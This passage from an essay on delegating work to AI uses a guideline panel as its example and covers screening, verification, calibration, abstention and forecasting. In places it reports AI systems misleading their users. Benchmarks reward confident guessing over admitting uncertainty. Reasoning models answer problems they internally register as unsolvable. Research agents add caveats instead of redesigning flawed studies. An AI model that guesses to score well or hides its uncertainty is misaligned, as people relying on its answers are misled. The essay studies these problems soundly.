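The formula leaves out the cost of redoing the tasks in which the check catches an error. With d = 0.8, there are 8 such tasks per 100. If a person redoes them at the usual price and with the usual accuracy, the total rises from 22 to about 27. The formula also leaves out correct answers that the checker wrongly rejects, which matter a lot in some of the experiments below.

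Treating r and d as independent would be a mistake, because people who seldom see an error may stop looking for one, and the errors a better system still makes may be harder to spot. If accuracy rose from 90% to 97% but the check caught only 30% of errors instead of 80%, delegating would cost 23, slightly more than before.

Tomašev and colleagues also argue that, for tasks with serious consequences, an AI system can cost more than a human delegate once rigorous monitoring is included. They contrast tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, with open-ended research, where the delegator needs either great trust in the delegate or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. Most of the panel's tasks fall between these two.

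### Screening the 10,000 abstracts

Sensitivity is the share of relevant abstracts that a screening system finds, and specificity is the share of irrelevant ones that it discards. Suppose the panel's system has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 98%. It finds 96 of the 100 relevant abstracts and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 irrelevant ones. The members then read 294 abstracts, which takes about five hours instead of 167. The system discards the other 9,706, including 4 relevant ones.

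Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of the system's performance. The system sorts 98% of the abstracts correctly, but a program that discarded all 10,000 would score 99%.

Rates like these are realistic. Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025) reported similar ones in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* for a screening system built on language models. Pairs of human reviewers were about as good at discarding irrelevant studies but missed considerably more of the relevant ones. The system was also more accurate than people at extracting data from the studies. The team was evaluating its own system, so independent tests on other topics would be more convincing. Still, the alternative to an imperfect system is a pair of human reviewers, who also miss studies.

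The 198 false alarms do little harm, because members will read those abstracts and reject them. The 4 missed studies are much harder to detect. Suppose the panel spends about eight hours reading a random sample of 500 discards and finds nothing relevant. By the rule of three that applied to the sealed box, the members can be 95% confident only that the miss rate among the discards is below 3/500, or 0.6%. The system, which found 96 relevant studies, could therefore have missed as many as 58 among the 9,706 discards, which would be a sensitivity of 62%. If it had missed 20, a sample of 500 would still contain none of them about one time in three.

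To rule out ten or more missed studies with the same confidence, the members would have to read about 2,500 discards, a quarter of the pile. This would take 42 hours and use up a good part of the time that delegation saved. Because relevant studies are so rare among the discards, the members would spend nearly all of those hours reading abstracts that everyone would have discarded.

Testing the system on studies already known to be relevant is more efficient. The panel might take 100 of these from earlier reviews of similar drugs and mix them into the pile. If the system finds all 100, its sensitivity on studies of that kind is very probably above 97%, so it has probably missed at most about three of the panel's own studies. But this test again relies on the system's record, and it fails if the missed studies differ from the planted ones, for example because their abstracts use an old code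 name for the drug. A sensible panel would use both methods, and perhaps start with the discards the system was least confident about.

Average sensitivity counts every missed study equally, though some matter more than others. Missing a trial with 40 patients may not change the pooled estimate at all, whereas missing the only trial that reported a fatal side effect could reverse the recommendation.

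### Summaries and references

Extracted numbers are fairly quick to check, because the system can show the sentence each one came from. A summary is harder to check, because someone has to read the original to find out whether it left out anything important, and then the summary has saved no time.

Summaries can state a finding more broadly than the original supports, and this error is easy to miss. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for it by comparing summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. For example, a trial might report that a drug reduced deaths among the men over 60 who took part, and the summary might say that the drug reduces deaths. Many of the models often made this error, and their summaries overgeneralised far more often than summaries written by people. Telling the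 models to be accurate made the problem worse, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The models tested are now old, so the results are better evidence of what to look for than of how often it happens today.

An overgeneralised summary is a bigger problem for the panel than a garbled one because it reads clearly and contains no false numbers, but omits the words ("men", "over 60") that determine which patients the recommendation should cover. A member could check for this in a couple of minutes, without reading everything, by comparing the population in each summary with the population in the trial's methods section.

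Even an easy check helps only if someone does it. Anyone can look up a reference in under a minute, yet papers citing works that don't exist have become more common. Retraction Watch reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found such citations in about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread, although the audit cannot show who or what invented each reference. Authors, reviewers and editors could all have caught these errors. According to R&D World, the affected papers included 28 clinical trial studies and 79 systematic reviews, the kind of literature guideline panels rely on.

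### What a computer can check in a proof

In mathematics, a proof can be written in the programming language Lean in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. This check takes people little time and catches nearly every invalid step. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company said that finding the solution took the model about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

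On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts. They covered 372 families of results, chosen from the model's work on about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs and some only to clarify statements or correct a citation.

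Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems. Within a day or so, people had found something to change in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. That figure isn't an error rate, because nobody had checked all the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT whom Infobae quotes, expects most of the results to be right or fixable. But he is concerned about the more than half of the proofs that have no Lean version, and expects some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

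Checking those proofs requires a specialist and may take a long time. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

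Lean verifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions supplied, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the authors claim in words. For example, if a mistake in a definition means that no objects of a certain kind exist, any theorem about all such objects is trivially true, and Lean would accept its proof even though the theorem is worthless.

Several of OpenAI's results have raised such questions. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier-Stokes does not match the proof in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So the result may well be right, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why is studying an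 argument that no computer has verified.

A dispute over a later result concerns what was proved. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework on which particle physics depends, exists in the strict mathematical sense. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the verified statement is a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the prover also establishes further properties. According to a follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists to whom OpenAI had entrusted the proof mainly checked the pure Yang-Mills material for agreement between the Lean code and the claims in words. Both posts are by a harsh critic of the company, but running Lean cannot settle whether the theorem is the one that people wanted.

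Lean also does not show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. Finding them was useful, but a Lean check would have confirmed the proofs without revealing that they were already published.

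In the formula, d is close to 1 for gaps in the logic of a formalised proof and 0 for a wrong statement or a false claim of novelty. People can concentrate on the last two, which is usually far less work than checking every line. The same division of labour suits pooling trials, where software can check the arithmetic but not whether the trials belong together.

### AI-run research

Research with no formal statement to verify is at the opposite end of the range. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and a separate computing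 budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature searches, repairs to their computing environment and hundreds of experiments, but their research judgement was much worse. They proposed hypotheses similar to the original authors', then abandoned the most promising ones after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. One agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no signal of the kind it was looking for could work, which a reviewer called "a huge leap".

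The agents could also have AI systems review their drafts, which would be a very cheap check if it worked. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. But it listed serious flaws among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Testing whether the AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones would require some good papers.

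Human review can be slow or unreliable. An expert who had spent months on the same question could see what was wrong, but the grading took days, and few questions have such an expert. Ordinary conference review is quicker but much less reliable. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A panel that asked an agent for a complete study and sent it to one hurried reviewer would therefore be relying on a check with a low d.

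The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, failed in much the same ways. The experiment gives more support for delegating the engineering of a study than for delegating the choice of what would count as an answer.

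### When the output outgrows the reviewers

Software companies provide the best evidence of what happens to checking when producing work takes less effort. Programmers submit their changes as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reviews before they are merged into the shared code. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

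| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more of them without comment. If only reviews with comments caught errors, and they caught 80% of the errors in the pull requests they covered, then the share of all errors caught by people would have fallen from 31% to 17%.

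However, quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was added, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same body of code than a new feature, though this is only a rough sign that the change needed no repair. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or many of the lost human reviews may have found few problems anyway. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss slow-growing problems, such as code that nobody understands. They also regard the company, with its unlimited AI budget, as a near-ideal setting, so the gain in output is more an upper bound than a typical result.

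Studies of open-source software give mixed evidence on how closely people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with an AI tool went through without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code of AI developers and found that the median review rate was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for other changes. But the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few very active accounts. When people do review AI code, the review may take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review.

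The guideline panel could easily end up like the software company. If AI lets the same dozen members produce four guidelines a year instead of one, each guideline will get about a quarter of their attention unless the panel decides in advance which checks to protect.

### Do people catch the errors?

All of this assumes that a person who looks at a wrong result has a fair chance of noticing the error. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest earlier review of the evidence, pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to do worse on tasks that required a decision and better on tasks that required creating something, such as a text. They also did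 better where people alone outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI alone outperformed people.

This last pattern makes sense if people are poor at telling when the AI is wrong. A doctor who is right less often than the system will overrule some of its right answers and accept some of its wrong ones, and the harm from overruling right answers can outweigh the benefit of catching wrong ones. The panel should therefore not assume that adding a human check to an accurate screening system improves it. However, most of the experiments predate today's language models, and many showed people little more than a prediction, with no source to consult.

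Trials with language models have found similar problems. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave doctors trained in using AI a set of diagnostic cases with advice from ChatGPT. For one group, they inserted deliberate errors into some of the advice. That group diagnosed the cases markedly less well than the doctors who saw the advice without the errors. So knowing that a system makes mistakes isn't enough to catch them, even for people with the relevant expertise.

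The kind of help an AI system gives also seems to affect how well people catch its errors. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that in his own experiments people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the direct answers later turned out to be wrong, these people were worse at detecting even obvious errors. His article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

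Spatola also cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, above all when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to scrutinise the answer. For example, a member will probably check an extracted number if that only takes a glance at a highlighted sentence, but will be tempted to trust the system if checking means reading a 40-page trial report.

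The panel can measure how well its members catch errors. Airport security services test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures and counting how many the screeners catch. Similarly, the panel's librarian could alter 50 of the numbers that the system extracted before the members check them, keep a list, and restore the original numbers afterwards. If the members catch 40 of the 50, their check is about as good as the one in the first row of the cost table. If they catch 15, and the other costs are as in that table, the panel would do better to have a person extract the numbers.

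## Uncertainty and knowing when not to answer

Checking costs less when the members know which results to check. If the system could flag the numbers it had probably extracted wrongly, they could reread those trial reports and leave the rest alone. Handling uncertainty involves four functions, and a system can do one of them well while failing at another:

- **Estimating a probability**, such as the 85% chance that the drug's benefit is real.
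- **Noticing a gap**, or recognising that a case lies outside what one knows. The trials included too few pregnant women, so the 85% doesn't apply to them.
- **Withholding an answer**, as the panel does for pregnant women.
- **Deciding what to do about the ignorance**, for example whether to search further, ask somebody, hand the case to a specialist, pay for a new trial or act anyway.

### Calibration and the Brier score

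A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% should be true, and the same should hold at every other level. Nobody can judge calibration from a single claim, because even a calibrated system will be wrong on about one in five of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80%.

A calibrated system can still be useless. Since 1% of the panel's abstracts are relevant, a program that gave every abstract a 1% chance of being relevant would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone find the 100 relevant ones. A useful system also has to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones, an ability statisticians call discrimination.

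The Brier score reflects both properties. For each claim, take the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false) and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Here are three made-up systems that each assess the same 100 claims, half of which are true:

| System | Probabilities it gives | Brier score |
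|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for every claim | 0.25 |
| B | 90% for 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 are true | 0.09 |
| C | 100% and 0% for the same two groups | 0.10 |

A and B are both calibrated, but only B separates true claims from false ones. C separates them as well as B does, and its score is only slightly worse than B's even though C is badly overconfident.

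### When to hand a case over

Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of 20 and handing the case to a person causes a loss of 1, in any unit. If the system's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected loss from answering is 20(1 − p). This is less than 1 only if p is above 95%, so the system should answer those cases and hand over the rest. In general, if an error causes a loss of L and a handover causes a loss of h, the threshold is 1 − h/L. C. K. Chow (1970) worked out a rule of this kind for pattern recognition. The rule takes the two losses as given, and who should set them is a question about values.

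The rule depends on calibration. If a system gives 95% confidence to answers that are right only 85% of the time, its stated confidence implies an average loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1 per answer, the same as handing over. The actual average loss is 0.15 × 20 = 3, three times as much.

With the same costs, system B hands over every claim, at a cost of 1 per claim, because it is never more than 90% confident. System C never hands over a claim, and its 10% of wrong answers bring its average cost to 2 per claim, twice that of B, although their Brier scores differ by only 0.01.

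With a higher confidence threshold, the system gives fewer wrong answers but also answers fewer cases. Suppose a calibrated system has to extract 1,000 numbers from trial reports. It is 99% confident of 600, 90% confident of 250 and 60% confident of 150.

| The system answers | Answers | Wrong answers | Total cost if an error costs 20 | Total cost if an error costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 1,000 | 91 | 1,820 | 455 |
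| At 90% and above | 850 | 31 | 770 | 305 |
| At 99% only | 600 | 6 | 520 | 430 |
| No case | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the penalty for an error is 20, the system should answer 600 cases and hand over 400. If the penalty is 5, the threshold falls to 80% and the system should answer 850.

An accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of cases answered. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) compares two models with 85% accuracy, one of which abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%. Current leaderboards don't distinguish between them. The paper recommends reporting the abstention rate and a calibration check alongside accuracy. Without the calibration check, nobody can tell whether a model that abstains often is abstaining in the right cases.

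The rule also assumes that specialists get every case right. If they are wrong in 3% of the cases they receive, a hand-over costs 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.6, and the threshold falls to 92%. Their error rate may be higher than usual, because the cases that a system hands over are likely to be hard for people too. A panel that hands 400 cases to one busy member also gives that person too much to review, as happened at the software company whose reviewers had too many pull requests.

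### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The team, most of whom work at OpenAI, attributes such guesses to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn a person's birthday only from text that mentions it. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities match its training text, its error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

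Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. A typical benchmark awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who train models to do well on these tests are likely to train them to guess.

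Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question should state a confidence target, t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

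This is equivalent to the hand-over rule. If a wrong answer costs 20 and a hand-over costs 1, a right answer saves 1 compared with handing over, and a wrong answer costs 19 more. That ratio of 19 equals t/(1 − t) when the target t is 95%.

Some school examinations have long deducted points for wrong answers, as did earlier tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the confidence target. Otherwise, the hidden penalty determines whether the test favors models that guess when unsure or models that decline to answer. They want these penalties in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because developers can easily neglect a separate test for hallucination.

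The proof about grading shows what the tests reward, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from those tests. If much of it does, developers can reduce guessing by changing what the tests reward, without building a new kind of model.

### Can a language model suspend judgement?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues believe that a language model cannot suspend judgement at all. In their view, when a model writes "I'm not sure", that is just more plausible text, unconnected to any internal signal of confidence.

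But a system can abstain without monitoring itself in the human sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers only the questions stored in its database and the calculations its calculator can do, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

Evidence is mixed on whether language models have usable signals of their own errors, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026). Models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task. On a few tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's confidence did, although these experiments often had fewer than 50 examples. In other experiments, models were largely overconfident and, unlike people, failed to adjust their confidence after doing badly. Models on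 opposite sides of a debate could both be highly confident of winning.

The results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. They can ask the model for a percentage, use its token probabilities, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The M-ratio compares how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it should, given the system's performance on the task. A ratio of 1 means that confidence separates them as well as expected. Liu and colleagues report ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 for confidence that models stated in words, and about 0.85 to 1.05 for confidence computed from token probabilities. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models have information about whether their answers are right and lose some of it when they put their confidence into words.

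The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model reports. When researchers asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 75% of the responses fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave consistently better results. A panel that sets its threshold at 95% may therefore find that the system gives 95% to almost everything. It would do better to test several ways of obtaining a confidence figure on cases with known answers.

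A weaker version of the objection fits these findings better. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, accept that some internal signals correlate with errors, though not consistently across models and tasks. They argue that models lack a component that interprets these signals and acts on them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this for models trained to reason at length before answering. These models' internal states differed between solvable and unsolvable problems, but the models often answered the unsolvable ones anyway.

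So noticing a gap and withholding an answer can occur separately, and improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other. But the missing component can be outside the model. If an ordinary program compares the model's drafts and refers conflicting ones to a person, the panel is delegating abstention to the whole system, including that program, and should test it as a whole. Agreement between drafts is an imperfect sign that an answer is correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

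### How often models abstain when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test so far. It gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. Each question had no known answer, rested on a false premise, was out of date, was a matter of opinion, was unclear in its intent or lacked an essential detail. The team made unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones. An answer counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or asked for clarification.

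The models were good at abstaining on questions with no known answer but struggled with the other kinds. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and some models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. Carefully written instructions increased abstention. The test used models from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, so the rates are out of date, but its question types are still useful for testing current systems.

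*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) found that models abstained too much on answerable questions as well as too little on unanswerable ones. It gave models evidence from several sources, such as sound and pictures, and made some of the sources conflict. When the conflict made the question unanswerable, people abstained in about 98% of cases, and no model did so in more than 82%. When one reliable source remained, people almost never abstained, but models often did. Step-by-step reasoning brought eight of the ten models closer to people's behavior, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made abstention worse. The tasks and interventions differed, so it is too early to say whether reasoning helps or hurts abstention in general.

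*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, on questions that combine text and images. One set-up counted an answer as an abstention if the model's stated confidence was below a threshold. Sonnet 4.5 got about 66% of the answerable questions right and declined about 53% of the unanswerable ones. When several copies worked in sequence, they declined about 91% of the unanswerable questions, but their accuracy on the answerable ones fell to about 46%. Together, the copies were more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

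Many language models abstain most of the time in some of these tests, which refutes the claim that they cannot abstain. The evidence supports fairly well the practical worry that a model can't be relied on to abstain when it should unless somebody has tested it on that kind of case. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than all those tested here and may do better. The panel could check its system by planting 50 trial reports that don't state the number of deaths and counting how often the system leaves that field empty. It should also count how often the system leaves the field empty when the report does state the number.

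### Forecasting

Forecasting is the clearest case of people delegating an estimate to AI, because events eventually show how good the estimates were. A model also cannot have seen the answers to questions about the future in its training, as Epoch AI points out about ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. ForecastBench collects probabilities on questions generated automatically from databases, such as series of share prices, and on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

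ForecastBench scores the answers with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that 100% means perfect foresight and that answering 50% every time gives a score of 50%. The change of scale doesn't affect the rankings.

The best AI systems have quickly caught up with top human forecasters. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leading system, from the firm Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for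 recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning.

In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the questions included the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Participants earned the most points by being closest to the truth for the longest time, so they benefited from being right early and updating their forecasts. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system.

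"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether it could rule out equal accuracy between the AI systems and superforecasters, and it couldn't. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for xAI's and Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.15 means that if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the same direction would appear about 15% of the time. The results are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest gap.

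Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison between human and AI forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute that made the comparison has to extrapolate to compare them with later AI forecasts, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. The institute plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

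Another objection is that an AI system can score well on ForecastBench by repeating market prices, which adds nothing to what the market had already established. ForecastBench shows participants the current price for questions that come from prediction markets, and Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) compared forecasters with the prices they had seen and found that, as of 11 August, none of the 527 on ForecastBench had reliably beaten those prices. The median superforecast hadn't either, so this is a weakness of the test as much as of the AI systems. It matters for anyone who wants a forecast on a question with no market, as most of the panel's questions would be.

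Forecasters who work with AI firms are also cautious about the tournaments. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with the forecasting firm Preseen, describes AI systems as now close to skilled human forecasters. But it compares the tournament results to exhibition matches, because the human entrants in the Metaculus Cup aren't necessarily the best in the world and the contest covers only four months.

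Despite these objections, delegating ordinary short-term questions to AI still seems reasonable. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one from the firm FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At that price, even a slightly less accurate system would be the better choice for most questions. For example, a panel deciding whether to wait for a large trial could ask an AI forecaster how likely the trial is to report within six months. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, customers of the firm Mantic already use such forecasts in trading decisions, and the firm has also worked for the British government.

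### A situation without precedent

These records are much weaker evidence of accuracy on questions unlike those in the tests. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, after philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that these infections would halve in the United States by 2040. In five minutes the system gave a probability of 7%, citing reasons such as the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, decades of failed vaccine research and the difficulty of getting people to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness.

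A reader can check those reasons today but can't check the 7% until 2040. Even then, checking it may be impossible because, as the system's output noted, the United States doesn't routinely measure how many people have colds. A good record on questions that resolve in four months is weak evidence of calibration on one that resolves in 14 years. Human forecasters have the same problem, so the system's lack of a long-range record is not in itself a reason to prefer them.

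A funder could ask whether they would decide differently if the chance were 2% rather than 20%. If the project is worth supporting at both, the exact figure doesn't matter. If the decision depends on whether the chance is 5% or 10%, no forecaster can settle it, and the funder has to decide how to act without a reliable probability.

The panel's own forecasts are also difficult because they are conditional. It wants to know how many people would die if it recommended the drug, and how many if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. A win in the Metaculus Cup is therefore not a reason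 to delegate forecasts of a policy's effects to an AI system.

### A question with a false premise

Suppose a member asks why the drug works better in women than in men, when no trial has found that it does. A system could offer four explanations with a careful probability for each, but all four would explain a difference that has not been shown to exist. The system needs to recognize the unsupported premise and point it out, which is more useful than saying "I don't know".

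Handing this case back to the member who asked won't help by itself, because she believes the premise. The system has to show her what the trials found. She may also insist she is right. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that a system should keep signalling the limits of its answers throughout a conversation, including when a user questions an answer, asks for confirmation or provides new information.

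The panel can reduce the problem by making the search for false premises a separate task. Before the system answers, it could list what the question takes for granted and find a source for each item. A member can then check that list much faster than a long explanation. This check will miss any assumption that neither the system nor the member recognises as one.

### Information that only the person asking has

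Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A 4-kilogram dog would need 20 milligrams, and a 40-kilogram dog would need 200. A system that assumes an average weight could give a dose several times too high or too low.

The system won't learn the dog's weight from a larger model, a longer search or a specialist who has never seen the dog. The hand-over rule works poorly here if it only lets the system answer or refer the case to an expert. The owner can weigh the dog in a minute, so the system should almost always ask for the weight. Models in *AbstentionBench* often gave definite answers to questions with missing details, and they almost never abstained on one set of medical questions.

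Asking for the weight is also much better than adding a general warning. Karnatak and colleagues consider a signal of uncertainty useful when it includes what the user should do about it. "Please consult a professional" applies to any medical question, so the owner wouldn't learn from it that the only missing information is a weight they could get with bathroom scales.

When an agent works overnight for the panel, there may be nobody available to answer questions. Suppose it finds that the drug's benefit depends on a blood test, but it has no information on whether the health service's clinics can offer that test. It could stop until morning, guess, or prepare a draft for each case and put the question at the top. Preparing two drafts takes a little more computing but saves the members a wasted day. Continuing without an answer would be reckless if the agent's next step were to send the guideline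 to every clinic. The panel can decide in advance which steps an agent may take on an assumption and which must wait for an answer, based mainly on how easily someone could undo them.

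## Values in the decision to accept a claim

The hand-over rule assumes that somebody has already decided how bad a wrong answer would be. The panel has to make the same kind of judgment when it votes on the drug. An 80% chance that the drug does more good than harm doesn't settle whether to recommend it, because the members also have to consider how bad it would be to recommend a harmful drug or to withhold a good one.

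### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because of this risk, value judgements are part of science itself:

- Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
- Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
- A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to decide that its probability is high enough.
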